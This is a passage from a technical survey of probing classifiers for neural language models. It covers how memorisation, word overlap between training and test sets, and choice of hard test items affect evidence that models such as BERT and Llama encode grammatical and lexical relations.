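Ettinger (2020) reported that BERT is "very strong at associating nouns with hypernyms", based on how it completed 18 sentences such as "A robin is a ...". In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) checked whether BERT answered consistently when they changed the wording from singular to plural.

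With nine categories to choose from, BERT completed all 18 singular sentences correctly but only 78% of the plural ones ("Robins are ..."). Ravichander and colleagues then expanded the set to 576 sentences. BERT got 68% right in the singular and 44% in the plural, and it got both forms right for 37%. For "cars are", its top prediction was "trees". A much older method, picking the category with the most similar word2vec vector, got both forms right 44% of the time.

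BERT did better, with 78% correct, on pairs that occur in Wikipedia in the form "[hyponym] is a [hypernym]". Ravichander and colleagues suspect that this was partly because BERT had memorized sentences from its training text, an effect that no split of a probe's data can remove.

A model can fail to complete a sentence even if its vectors contain the answer, so they also trained a probe. Its inputs were BERT's vectors for two words, each from its own Wikipedia sentence, plus the vectors' difference and element-by-element product. With these inputs and a hidden layer of 300 units, it could compare the two words in ways that Levy's linear classifiers could not. The false pairs were fairly hard because the wrong hypernym came from the same broad group as the right one (animals, plants or objects).

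The test hypernyms had appeared in training in one condition but not in the other. The hyponyms were new in both. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and guessing gives 50.

| Input to the probe | Hypernyms seen in training | Hypernyms unseen |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, both words | 92.8 | 58.5 |
| BERT, hypernym only | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Best static embeddings, both words | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Best static embeddings, hypernym only | 56.3 | 56.1 |

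BERT's lead over static embeddings nearly disappears under the stricter condition. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that the probe detected no systematic hypernymy function in BERT's vectors.

The probe that reached 92.8% probably learned a separate rule for each hypernym, matching "bird" with vectors in one region and "fish" with vectors in another. Such rules would work for an unfamiliar bird but not for an unfamiliar category. Lexical memorisation of the kind Levy and colleagues described does not explain the result, because a probe that saw only the hypernym did no better than chance.

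The small number of hypernyms might explain the drop. The amount of training data doesn't, because the two conditions had similar numbers of examples, about 5,900 to 7,900 per fold. All the pairs came from the same nine categories, so after some were held out, the probe had at most eight hypernyms to learn a general relation from. The 58.5% result is good evidence that the probe did not learn such a relation, but weaker evidence that BERT's vectors do not contain one.

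### Six relations under a lemma-level split

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, gave their probe much more variety. They took nouns with 8,159 different lemmas from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators have marked the sense of each word. The probe had to tell apart six relations and a seventh class of unrelated pairs. It gives each relation r the score

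z_r = wᵀ W_r v

where w and v are the vectors of the two words and W_r is a learned matrix. Because this multiplies elements of one vector by elements of the other, the score can depend on how well the two words fit together.

Cao and colleagues divide the lemmas into four groups and hold out each group in turn. The probe trains on pairs whose lemmas are both in the other three groups and is tested on pairs whose lemmas are both in the held-out group. The researchers drop pairs with only one lemma in the held-out group. Because the split is by lemma, if "body" and "leg" are in the training data, "bodies" and "legs" cannot appear in the test data. They also exclude pairs that occur in the same sentence, because co-occurrence might reveal the relation.

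By the same arithmetic as before, a random division into four leaves about 56% of the pairs for training and 6% for testing in each round. Across the four rounds, a pair has only a one in four chance of being tested, because both its lemmas must fall into the same group. Cao and colleagues repeat the procedure ten times. If each repetition divides the lemmas again at random, about 94% of pairs get tested at least once.

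The next table shows results for the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The "gain" columns give the probe's F1 minus the F1 of a probe trained on random vectors, which can learn only how common each relation is. The last column is the share of pairs for which the probe predicted the right relation in both orders, for example hypernymy for (robin, bird) and hyponymy for (bird, robin).

| Relation of second word to first | Example | Llama F1 | Llama gain | Static embedding gain | Llama right in both orders |
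|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | robin, bird | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Hyponym | bird, robin | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Whole | leg, body | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Part | body, leg | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Synonym | coach, bus | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Antonym | day, night | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated | – | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.36 | – |

Hypernyms, hyponyms, wholes and parts remain moderately decodable from Llama's vectors, and clearly more so than from static embeddings. Synonyms and antonyms are barely decodable, and Llama's vectors have no advantage over static embeddings for them. The probe is best at recognising unrelated pairs. Even for hypernyms, it classifies both orders of a word pair correctly only a quarter of the time.

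Cao and colleagues also tested indirect hypernyms such as (robin, animal) after training only on direct ones such as (robin, bird). Llama's gain over random vectors shrank as the number of steps between the words grew, and at nine steps it was below zero.

These scores aren't comparable with the 58.5% for BERT, which came from a yes-or-no task. Without results for a random split, we also can't tell how much word overlap would have raised them. Even with the lemma split and the random vectors, the probe could still be relying partly on recognising category words like "object". Mismatched pairs of the kind Levy and colleagues used would test for that more directly.

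Cao and colleagues measured how much the probe depends on each word's own form and how much on its context. Hiding the word lowered Llama's F1 for hypernyms by 0.17 on average, while scrambling the context lowered it by 0.06. In ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, context mattered slightly more. Hiding the word lowered F1 by 0.11, and scrambling the context lowered it by 0.15. So a probe can depend heavily on which word it is reading even when it has not memorized a label for that word.

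## Word-disjoint splits for parts of speech and word forms

Researchers usually probe for parts of speech and inflections in whole sentences, which are harder than word pairs to divide into training and test sets with no words in common. Bisazza and Tump still used a word-disjoint split to probe translation networks in 2018, and some of their conclusions contradicted those of a well-known 2017 study.

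### Morphology in translation networks

Neural translation systems of that period had an encoder that turned each word of the source sentence into a vector and a decoder that produced the translation from those vectors. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) tested how well the vectors predict morphology, the way a word's form marks features such as number, gender and tense.

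They trained two-layer LSTM systems on TED talks to translate Arabic, German, French and Czech into English, and Arabic into Hebrew and German. They froze each system and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict a word's part of speech or its full morphological tag, which combines all the word's morphological features. Automatic taggers supplied most of the labels, so the probes had between 2 and 5.2 million training tokens. The same words could appear in both the training and test data.

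The probes did well even on the static embeddings that feed the encoder. For German parts of speech, they scored 91.1% on the embeddings, 93.6% on the first LSTM layer and 93.5% on the second. For French, they scored 92.1%, 95.1% and 94.6%. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that lower layers capture word structure best.

Their probes for Arabic parts of speech scored 89.6% on a system that translated into English and 88.3% on one that translated into Hebrew. This was their most surprising result, because Hebrew has rich morphology similar to that of Arabic, so translating into it might be expected to teach an encoder more about Arabic word forms. One possible explanation was that the English system translated better. To check, the researchers trained a system to reproduce its Arabic input. It did this almost perfectly, yet its vectors were worse for tagging. They concluded that better systems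 learn more informative vectors, but only if they translate rather than copy.

Belinkov and colleagues also looked separately at words absent from the training data. Most of their encoders learned one vector per word, but some built each word's vector from its letters. On Arabic parts of speech, the letter-based encoder was 14.3 points better than the word-based one overall and 37.6 points better on unseen words. They suggest that spelling matters less for common words because the word-based model has had enough examples of them. This is close to a description of memorisation, but the analysis only compares encoders and doesn't show how much memorised words contributed to either probe's score.

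### A random feature predicted with 98% accuracy

In *The Lazy Encoder*, Bisazza and Tump (2018) trained systems to translate the same 1.3 million French sentences into Italian, German and English. They chose these partly because the languages handle gender differently. The word for "apple" is feminine in French and Italian but masculine in German, and English nouns have no grammatical gender. Number usually carries over from French into all three languages.

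They used a separate linear probe for each feature: the gender and number of nouns and adjectives, and the tense of verbs. They took the labels from a French dictionary and dropped any word form whose label was ambiguous. Each remaining form had only one label, so a lookup table would correctly label every word it had stored.

To see how much this mattered, they assigned a made-up binary feature to a random half of the vocabulary, much like a control task. When the same words appeared in training and test, a linear probe predicted the feature from the static embeddings with 86% accuracy and a non-linear probe with 98%, compared with 50% for guessing.

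They therefore randomly divided the 30,000-word vocabulary into two lists of 15,000. They trained the probes on vectors of words from one list and tested them on vectors of words from the other, taken from different sentences. They did this for the contextual vectors too, and averaged the results over five random divisions.

On the static embeddings, the probes for gender, number and tense did no better than always guessing the most common class, even for frequent words. On the last LSTM layer, they did clearly better than this baseline for all three features. Bisazza and Tump conclude that these encoders capture morphology only in context. This surprised them because earlier work had found plenty of morphology in embeddings trained on French text alone.

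The gender result is stronger than it may look, because the split separates word forms, not lemmas. "Pomme" can be in the training data while its plural "pommes", which has the same gender, is in the test data. The probe still found nothing useful in the embeddings.

The target language made a significant difference only for gender, which was easiest to predict from the Italian system and hardest from the English one. The English system had no advantage on any feature, although it had the highest BLEU score, a measure of how closely translations match human ones. Bisazza and Tump then replaced every gender-marked word in the Italian translations with its masculine form. The BLEU score rose slightly, from 32.6 to 33.2, but accuracy on French gender fell sharply. This suggests that the encoder had learned gender mainly because it needed it to produce the right Italian words, not because Italian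 is closely related to French.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the split

The split probably explains much of the disagreement about static embeddings. Belinkov and colleagues used a non-linear probe and millions of training tokens, with words shared between the training and test sets, which makes it easy for a probe to memorise labels. A follow-up, *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019), reports that a lookup table of each word's most common tag scored 92.6% on French parts of speech and 88.4% on German. These scores are close to the 92.1% and 91.1% that the earlier probes reached on embeddings, though the data were different.

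However, the two groups also tested different properties. Part of speech may be easier to read from an embedding than gender, regardless of the split. Bisazza and Tump give no scores for their real features under an ordinary split, so we can't tell how much the word-disjoint split lowered them. Running both splits on the same network and features would settle this.

The two groups mostly agree about contextual vectors, and the 2019 figures suggest that the earlier scores did not come only from storing one tag per word. For full morphological tags in German, a linear probe scored 80.5% and the lookup table 68.3%, a gap of 12.2 points. Only 4.4% of the test tokens were out of vocabulary, so even if the probe got all of those right and the table got them all wrong, at least 7.8 points of the gap must come from words seen in training. The probe must have used something about the context of those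 words, though it could still have memorised combinations of neighbouring words, as Zhang and Bowman's probes seem to have done on untrained networks.

The split is a much less likely explanation for the disagreement about target languages. Word overlap was the same for every system that Belinkov and colleagues compared, so it would change their ranking only if some encoders made words easier to identify than others. A system trained to reproduce its input should make words easiest to identify, but such systems scored lowest. For German parts of speech, the system trained to reproduce German scored 89.3%, compared with 92.7% for the system trained to translate into Arabic and 93.5% for the one trained to translate into English.

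Bisazza and Tump point to two other differences between the studies. Belinkov and colleagues predicted all features as a single tag, which can hide a large change in gender alone. They also found only very small differences between target languages, which may not be significant. For parts of speech, English as the target language beat Hebrew by 1.3 points when the source was Arabic, and beat Arabic by 0.8 points when the source was German and 0.5 when it was Czech. With test sets of 16,000 to 25,000 tokens, the standard error of such a difference is roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points, so only the Czech result looks like sampling noise. But this estimate treats tokens as independent and leaves out variation between training runs of a translation system, which may well be larger.

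The source languages, training texts and network depths also differed. In 2019 Belinkov and colleagues repeated their claim but called the effect small and asked for more thorough study, given Bisazza and Tump's results.

### Comparing matched sets of words

A simpler approach is to keep an ordinary split and score seen and unseen test words separately. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, did this with linear probes on multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. Probes for Spanish and Afrikaans, which had the most training tokens, had the largest advantage on seen words. Some probes for Hebrew and Turkish did better on unseen words.

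Such gaps in accuracy between seen and unseen words are hard to interpret, because unseen words are mostly rare, and rare words aren't always harder to tag. Very common words are often irregular, while many unseen words in Turkish may be regular forms with clear endings, and so easier to tag. A probe could then memorise many of its training words and still score higher on unseen ones.

The Prague group behind *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* deals with this by choosing both sets of words in the same way:

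1. Split the training sentences at random into two halves, called "seen" and "unseen".
2. Train the probe only on the seen half.
3. Run the probe on the usual test sentences.
4. Call a word "seen" if it occurs in the seen half but not in the unseen half.
5. Call a word "unseen" if it occurs in the unseen half but not in the seen half.
6. Measure accuracy on each set of words and ignore all the others.

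The researchers split the words in half at random, so the two sets should be equally rare and equally difficult on average. Any consistent difference in accuracy must then come from whether the probe saw the word in training. They repeat the procedure with new random halves and pool the results.

The method provides little evidence about common words. If a word occurs in n training sentences, the chance that all of them land in a given half, seen or unseen, is about (1/2)ⁿ, which is about 3% for a word in five sentences and 0.1% for a word in ten. The Prague researchers are content to leave out function words, which they think a network may reasonably treat as special cases, but they consider the shortage of moderately common nouns and verbs a weakness.

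They tried the method on a Czech-to-English translation system, a transformer that reads whole words. The probes predicted parts of speech from either its static embeddings or its encoder's contextual output. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Vectors | Probe | Training sentences | Seen words | Unseen words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Linear | 50 | 98.5 | 74.3 | 24.1 |
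| Static | Linear | 1,000 | 97.0 | 82.8 | 14.2 |
| Static | Linear | 30,000 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 5.4 |
| Static | One hidden layer | 50 | 98.5 | 76.6 | 21.8 |
| Static | One hidden layer | 1,000 | 97.7 | 89.8 | 7.9 |
| Static | One hidden layer | 30,000 | 98.4 | 94.2 | 4.1 |
| Contextual | Linear | 50 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 3.3 |
| Contextual | Linear | 1,000 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Contextual | Linear | 30,000 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 0.0 |
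| Contextual | One hidden layer | 50 | 97.7 | 93.3 | 4.4 |
| Contextual | One hidden layer | 1,000 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 1.9 |
| Contextual | One hidden layer | 30,000 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 1.6 |

Memorisation raises scores on static embeddings. But these embeddings also contain part-of-speech information that generalises to new words, since the larger probe reaches 94.2% on words it wasn't trained on. Bisazza and Tump's negative result for gender, number and tense therefore doesn't extend to every grammatical property of a word.

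On contextual vectors, both probes do almost as well on unseen words as on seen ones. This is some of the best evidence that probes for part of speech can find a general pattern. It also shows that a probe can have a large capacity to memorise and still gain little accuracy from memorising. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a probe with one hidden layer learned 92.8% of random labels from ELMo. Here, a similar probe gained only 1.6 points from having seen a word in training. The contrast is large, although the networks and languages differ and the Prague figure covers only fairly rare words.

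The paper says that memorisation is more pronounced with the stronger probe. This is true for contextual vectors, but on static embeddings the probe with a hidden layer has the smaller gap at every training size, mostly because it does better on unseen words.

More training data also reduces the gap, which seems to contradict the advice to give probes less data. One reason may be that a linear probe trained on 50 sentences can fit nearly every word individually, while one trained on 30,000 has to find something that many words share. Its accuracy on static embeddings of seen words falls from 98.5% to 93.5%, so it can no longer fit every word individually. But the words being compared also change. They have to be missing from an entire half of the data, and with 30,000 sentences only much rarer words are. The gap of 0.0 is therefore weak evidence about how much the same probe memorises about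 common nouns.

### Sentences share words even when targets do not

A contextual vector contains some information about the neighbouring words, so using different target words for training and testing can't separate the two sets completely. For example, in the French phrase "la pomme verte" (the green apple), Bisazza and Tump might have "pomme" on their training list and "verte" on their test list. The probe would never train on the vector for "verte", but it might train on information about "verte" contained in the vector for "pomme". The Prague researchers like the approach but want to know how much this affects the results. Their own method excludes the words it tests as unseen from all of the probe's training sentences, so it can only evaluate words rare enough to be missing from half the data.

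Neither method removes "la", which occurs in both training and test sentences. A probe could learn that a vector with traces of "la" usually belongs to a feminine word. This rule would work for new nouns without the probe having memorised them, even if the network hadn't determined their gender. The experiment with altered Italian gives some reason to think that the probe relies on more than traces of "la". The French sentences were identical, including every "la", but gender became much harder to predict once the translations stopped marking it.

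Another option is to train the probe on isolated words, so that no information from neighbouring words can leak into the training vectors. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) does this with a two-class probe on Llama 2 7B, then tests it on different words in sentences from Wikipedia. The AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.94 for held-out words in isolation. Across 12 models, the difference was at most 0.04.

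The problem is greater when one vector represents a whole sentence. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What You Can Cram into a Single Vector*, built ten probing tasks for sentence vectors and kept the relevant words apart in four of them:

| Task | What the probe predicts | What the split keeps apart |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | Whether the main verb is past or present | The main verbs |
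| Subject number | Whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural | The subjects |
| Object number | Whether its direct object is singular or plural | The objects |
| Odd man out | Whether someone has replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one | The replacement words |

A classifier given only word counts still scored 77.7% on tense, 68.9% on subject number and 64.0% on object number, where guessing gives 50%. It couldn't have memorised the target words, so it must have used the rest of the sentence. Verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense, and in 95.2% of the tense test sentences the main verb was in the sentence's most common tense. A past-tense verb elsewhere, such as "lied" or "announced", was a good clue. The same classifier scored only 38.0% on the odd-man-out task, so individual words are little help there.

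### BERT and later models

*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) applied a word-disjoint split to contextual vectors on a much larger scale. Its 247 tasks in 42 languages cover case, gender, number and tense. Each task had 2,000 training examples and 200 test examples, and no target word occurred in both sets. The probes had a single hidden layer of 50 units.

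Average accuracy was 90.4% on multilingual BERT and 91.8% on XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model with more training text. Memorised target words can't explain these scores, but spelling and context can explain a good part of them. A small LSTM that read the sentence letter by letter and learned only from the same 2,000 examples averaged 85.0%. It beat at least one of the pretrained models on only eight tasks.

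The benefit of pretraining also depended heavily on the feature. On noun case, multilingual BERT scored 88.8% and the letter-based LSTM 78.9%. On verb gender, they scored 88.0% and 87.8%. A high score under a word-disjoint split may therefore be very weak evidence about the pretrained model if the answer is visible in the word's ending.

Splitting by word form may also be too weak when related forms share a label. A noun's singular and plural have the same gender, so training a gender probe on one form can raise its accuracy on the other. For number, the same overlap would tend to lower accuracy, because the two forms have different labels. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), which compares where multilingual models encode features such as number and case, avoids both problems by splitting its data by lemma.

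*Learning to Read Out* (2026) measures the effect of keeping all forms of a lemma on the same side of the split when probing the vectors of individual vocabulary entries in a language model. Its probes tested membership in 35 word categories at 32 points during the model's training. Under the ordinary split, 37% of the test words that belonged to a category had another form of the same lemma in the probe's training data. Keeping lemmas together lowered the median accuracy at the end of the model's training by 0.06. With four other random splits, the median drop in accuracy per category was about 0.04.

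One category, nouns for relations, fell to exactly 0.500 at every stage, so the probe's apparent success on it had come entirely from related word forms. Its 24 entries came from only 14 lemmas. Early in training, the choice of split barely changed the median, perhaps because forms of the same lemma did not yet have similar vectors. At the end of training, 34 of the 35 categories still beat the baselines built from random word groups and shuffled labels, although the researchers had calculated those baselines under the ordinary split.

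## Test items chosen because they are hard

Word-disjoint splits discard a lot of data, and when the probed words appear in whole sentences, training and test still share neighbouring words. Researchers can instead keep the dataset and change the test items. Some delete the test items that a memorising probe would get right, some reserve the difficult items for the test, and some replace the test words with invented ones. Most of these experiments used BERT and similar models. The harder tests usually weakened the evidence that the networks encode grammar, but deleting the memorisable items strengthened it.

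### Deleting the items a memoriser would get right

Tenney et al. and Liu et al. introduced edge probing in 2019. The probe receives the network's vectors for a span (one or more consecutive words) and predicts its label, such as "person" for "Barack Obama". In some tasks it receives the vectors for two spans and predicts how they are related, such as whether "Barack Obama" and "he" refer to the same person. The probe doesn't receive the rest of the sentence, so any information it has about the context must come from the spans' vectors.

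Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, checked 17 edge-probing datasets for test items that a probe could answer from memory. They used two heuristics, neither of which needs a network. Mem-Exact covers test items whose span occurs in training with a single label. For example, if "Google" occurs in the training data only as an organisation, a probe can label it correctly in the test by recall. But "Google" may also occur there with no label, where it means the search engine. Mem-Freq guesses from the distribution of a span's training labels, and covers the test items it guesses correctly.

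Mem-Exact covers 98.06% of the test items for part of speech in OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus. It covers only 5.2% in SPR-1, where the probe receives a verb and one of its arguments and predicts properties such as whether the argument was aware of the event. Coverage is lower in SPR-1 because pairs of spans recur much less often than single words.

Some of these figures don't fit the definitions. Mem-Freq can handle spans with one or several labels, so it should cover at least as many items as Mem-Exact, but its published figure is lower for all 17 datasets. Mem-Exact covers 97.11% of the part-of-speech items from the Penn Treebank. If each of those words had only one tag in training, a lookup table would score about 97%, yet Zhang and Bowman's lookup table scored 89.9% on similar text. Mem-Exact probably counts every test word that occurs in training with the same tag, even if it has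 other tags there too.

To find out whether probes rely on such recall, Ray Choudhury and Kalra deleted the Mem-Exact items from the test data and left the training data alone. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, with untrained copies of both. They report the loss as a share of the original accuracy:

drop = 100 × (full accuracy − filtered accuracy) / full accuracy

On chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases, a linear probe on BERT lost 12.03% of its accuracy, while the same probe on untrained BERT lost 25.47%. Probes on untrained networks lost more accuracy in 11 of the 17 datasets, and more than twice as much in eight of those.

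The next table gives results for linear probes on BERT. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for SPR-1, which uses F1. The full-test scores are calculated from the published drops and filtered scores.

| Dataset | Mem-Exact | Pretrained: full / filtered | Untrained: full / filtered | Lead of pretrained: full / filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes, part of speech | 98.1 | 96.5 / 81.6 | 62.1 / 17.4 | 34.5 / 64.2 |
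| CoNLL 2003, named entities | 86.9 | 96.8 / 88.0 | 82.8 / 54.3 | 14.0 / 33.7 |
| CoNLL, chunking | 89.9 | 92.6 / 81.4 | 67.5 / 50.3 | 25.1 / 31.1 |
| Penn Treebank, type of dependency | 62.2 | 86.6 / 78.6 | 52.6 / 33.6 | 34.0 / 45.0 |
| Penn Treebank, presence of dependency | 68.0 | 68.9 / 64.5 | 66.3 / 63.1 | 2.6 / 1.3 |
| SPR-1 | 5.2 | 70.9 / 70.7 | 60.7 / 60.7 | 10.2 / 10.0 |

Every score falls at least slightly, but in the first four rows the pretrained network's lead over the untrained networks grows. That lead is the evidence that pretraining matters, and the full test sets understate it because much of the untrained networks' accuracy on these tasks came from recall. On named entities, for example, the lead is 14 points on the full test set and 34 points on the items that can't be answered by recall.

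The filter exaggerates the contrast between pretrained BERT and the untrained network. If Mem-Exact works as the figures suggest, the remaining items are words the probe never saw in training and words it saw only with other tags. A memorising probe must get the second kind wrong, so the untrained network's 17.4% on part of speech is lower than it would be on new words alone. Only about 4,100 of the 212,121 OntoNotes items remain after filtering, and some of their unusual tags are probably annotators' mistakes. Pretrained BERT's 81.6% is more informative, because a probe can't reach it by memorising each word's label.

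The clearest exceptions are the two dependency-presence datasets, where the probe must predict whether two words are grammatically linked. On these datasets, the design of the probe may matter more than the network. Ray Choudhury and Kalra average the two words' vectors before passing them to the probe. Like the linear classifiers that Levy and colleagues criticised, a linear probe on this average can't measure how well two words go together. A probe with a hidden layer scored 86.7% on filtered Penn Treebank data with pretrained BERT and 80.1% with untrained BERT. Even with the hidden layer, filtering slightly reduced pretrained BERT's lead.

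### Do researchers still need description length?

Voita and Titov developed description-length probes to address the same problem. On four of their seven edge-probing datasets, probes on a trained network were not clearly more accurate than probes on an untrained one, but the labels needed a much shorter code when encoded using the trained network's representations. Ray Choudhury and Kalra reply that the accuracies were similar largely because of the datasets. Once they removed the memorisable items, accuracy alone separated trained from untrained networks in almost every case.

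They also question the method's theory. The length of the best code for a dataset D is roughly

L(D) = −log P(D | θ̂) + (p/2) log n + C

where θ̂ stands for the probe's fitted parameters, p is their number, n is the number of examples and C is negligible when n is large. The first term measures how well the probe fits the labels, and the second penalises complexity. A researcher who compares two networks usually trains the same kind of probe on the same examples, so p and n don't change and neither does the penalty. Ray Choudhury and Kalra therefore doubt that code length is inherently better than accuracy for comparing networks.

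This argument doesn't address the first term, which depends on how much probability the probe gives to each correct label and so can differ between two networks even when accuracy is equal. The approximation for the penalty also suits linear probes better than probes with hidden layers. A researcher with a large dataset can remove the memorisable items and go on using accuracy, and this practical point is stronger. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their claim to large datasets and don't reject description length in general.

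### Easy items for training, hard items for testing

Filtering removes items that a probe could get right by memorizing the word, but a probe can also use the words next to it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, ran Zhang and Bowman's neighbouring-word test on BERT, with a vocabulary of 8,282 words. At the best layers, the probes identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%. Accuracy was 24.2% for words two steps away and 14.7% for words three steps away.

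Kunz and Kuhlmann propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe might use only the identity of neighbouring words. Someone who knows that a word follows "the" and precedes "is" can often guess its part of speech without the network. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that researchers should rule this out before they claim to have found linguistic structure. They also argue that beating an untrained network isn't enough, since the trained one may just store the neighbouring words in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

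A year later they proposed a harder test. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, give every example e a hardness score m(e) and choose two cut-offs:

easy set = examples with m(e) < m₁

hard set = examples with m(e) > m₂

In an extrapolation split, the probe is trained on the easy set and tested on the hard set. A probe that has learned an abstract rule should be able to apply it to harder cases. By default, m₁ is the median score and m₂ is the 75th percentile.

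They tried this on BERT with a small probe of 64 hidden units and two tasks, part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling. In dependency labelling, the probe receives the vectors of two linked words and predicts their grammatical relation, such as subject or object. The next table lists the scoring functions.

| Scoring function | Task | Hardness of an example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Both | Number of words in the sentence |
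| Arc length | Dependency labelling | Distance between the two words, where neighbours have distance 1 |
| Most frequent tag | Part of speech | 0 if the word has its most common tag, otherwise 1 |
| Tag proportions | Part of speech | 1 minus the share of the word's training tokens that have this tag, and 1 for unseen words |
| Speed of learning | Both | 1/(c + 1), where c counts the correct answers that ten probes give at seven points early in training |
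| Loss | Both | Average error of ten trained probes on the example |

A low score on the hard set could mean that the set is hard for any probe. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore train a control probe on all the training examples, easy and hard, and test it on the same hard set. The difference between the control and the extrapolation probe shows how much training only on easy examples lowers accuracy. Part of that drop could come from having less data, but halving an ordinary training set lowered accuracy by at most one point.

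### Short arcs, long arcs and uncommon tags

Arc length gave one of the clearest results. With the default cut-offs, the probe trained only on neighbouring words and was tested on words at least five positions apart. Its accuracy never exceeded 46% at any layer. When Kunz and Kuhlmann added words two positions apart to the training set, the best score rose to 62%. The control, which trained on some long arcs, reached up to 85% on the same hard set, so long arcs are inherently harder, but a probe can learn most of them if its training data includes some.

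The neighbour experiment suggests one reason. When two linked words are adjacent, each one's vector contains strong traces of the other, and the probe may come to depend on these traces, which are mostly gone when the words are five positions apart. The types of relation also change with distance. Adjacent words are often an article or adjective with its noun, while arcs between clauses are mostly long. A probe trained on short arcs may have seen too few examples of some relations to learn them, and breaking down accuracy by relation would show how much this matters.

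Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that they find no evidence under this split that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge. That seems too strong, since the probe gets up to 62% right with dozens of possible relations. They also report that all their extrapolation probes beat random guessing, which suggests that the probes extract something useful. The result is better evidence that the probe's rule depends on distance than that the probe extracts nothing useful.

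Sentence length made much less difference. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained on sentences of fewer than 17 words and tested on sentences of more than 29, using cut-offs from a readability guide. They also tried cut-offs based on the lengths in the data. For part of speech, the extrapolation probe was mostly one or two points below the control, and never more than three. For dependency labelling, it fell as much as eight points below a standard probe on the full test set. The small effect isn't surprising, because long sentences still contain many easy words.

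The most-frequent-tag split tests memorisation more directly. If "run" is usually a verb in the training data, its verb tokens count as easy and its noun tokens as hard. A probe that has stored one tag per word will get every hard token of a familiar word wrong. The extrapolation probe scored 23 to 42 points below the standard probe, depending on the layer, and the control scored 11 to 35 points below it. Both did worst in the early layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the probe relies heavily on the word form in those layers and on more general information in the higher layers.

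This split also encourages the probe to rely on word identity, the habit it is meant to test for. Each word in the easy set has only its most common tag, so word identity predicts the label perfectly and training doesn't reward using context. The probe's failure on the hard set shows that it relied on word identity when doing so always worked in training. Ordinary text sometimes includes "run" as a noun, so training on it rewards using context to some extent. The control's score is therefore the better guide to how an ordinary probe handles uncommon tags.

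### Why not let the probe decide what is hard?

Kunz and Kuhlmann tried choosing hard test items by how fast a probe learns them and by its loss on them, and they advise against both. These measures seem less arbitrary than counting words because they come from the probes themselves.

Splitting the data by how quickly examples were learned produced the largest gaps. But the control did about as well on its hard set as the standard probe did on ordinary test data, and slightly better at nearly every layer in dependency labelling, so the "hard" items were evidently not very hard. The extrapolation probe did poorly because it was trained on quickly learned examples, which probably left out whole patterns. A probe can't be expected to extend a pattern that is missing from its training data, and it is difficult to tell afterwards which patterns were missing.

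The loss-based split is nearly circular because its hard set consists of the examples on which trained probes make the largest errors, which guarantees a low score. The result is also hard to interpret, since these examples may have nothing else in common. Splits based on arc length or the most frequent tag are cruder, but with them a researcher can say exactly how the test data differ from the training data.

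A probe can fail on an extrapolation split even when the vectors encode the property. Many rules can fit the easy examples, and the probe may have learned one that doesn't extend to the hard ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept this risk of false negatives because probes do so well even on random word vectors that they consider false positives the bigger problem. This is reasonable as long as researchers don't report a failed test as proof that the property is absent.

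### Parsing the Jabberwocky

A test sentence can also be hard because it contains made-up words. Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" describes "slithy toves", and English speakers can tell that "toves" is a plural noun and "slithy" an adjective without knowing what either means. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018) points out that studies of human speakers had long used such sentences to separate grammar from meaning. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) applied the idea to probes.

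Their probes predict a sentence's dependency tree, in which each link joins a word to its grammatical parent. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, learns a matrix B so that the squared distance

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

between the vectors of two words matches the number of links between them in the tree. Maudslay and Cotterell score it by the correlation between predicted and true distances. Their other probe, which they call the perceptron probe, learns distances from which an algorithm can build the right tree. They score it by the percentage of true links that the tree contains, ignoring direction and type.

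They trained both probes on ordinary English sentences, using vectors from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They then tested the probes on sentences in which they had replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words, keeping endings such as the plural -s. Each replacement came from a list of 1,361 invented forms and matched the detailed part of speech of the original word. The sentences kept their syntax trees, so a probe that relied only on grammar should have done equally well on both versions.

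All the probes did worse. The perceptron probe lost 15.4 percentage points on average across the three models, although with BERT it still beat the best static baseline by 20.4 points. With the structural probe, little was left of the models' advantage over a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length:

| Model | Lead on ordinary sentences | Lead on nonsense sentences | Reduction |
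|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 77% |

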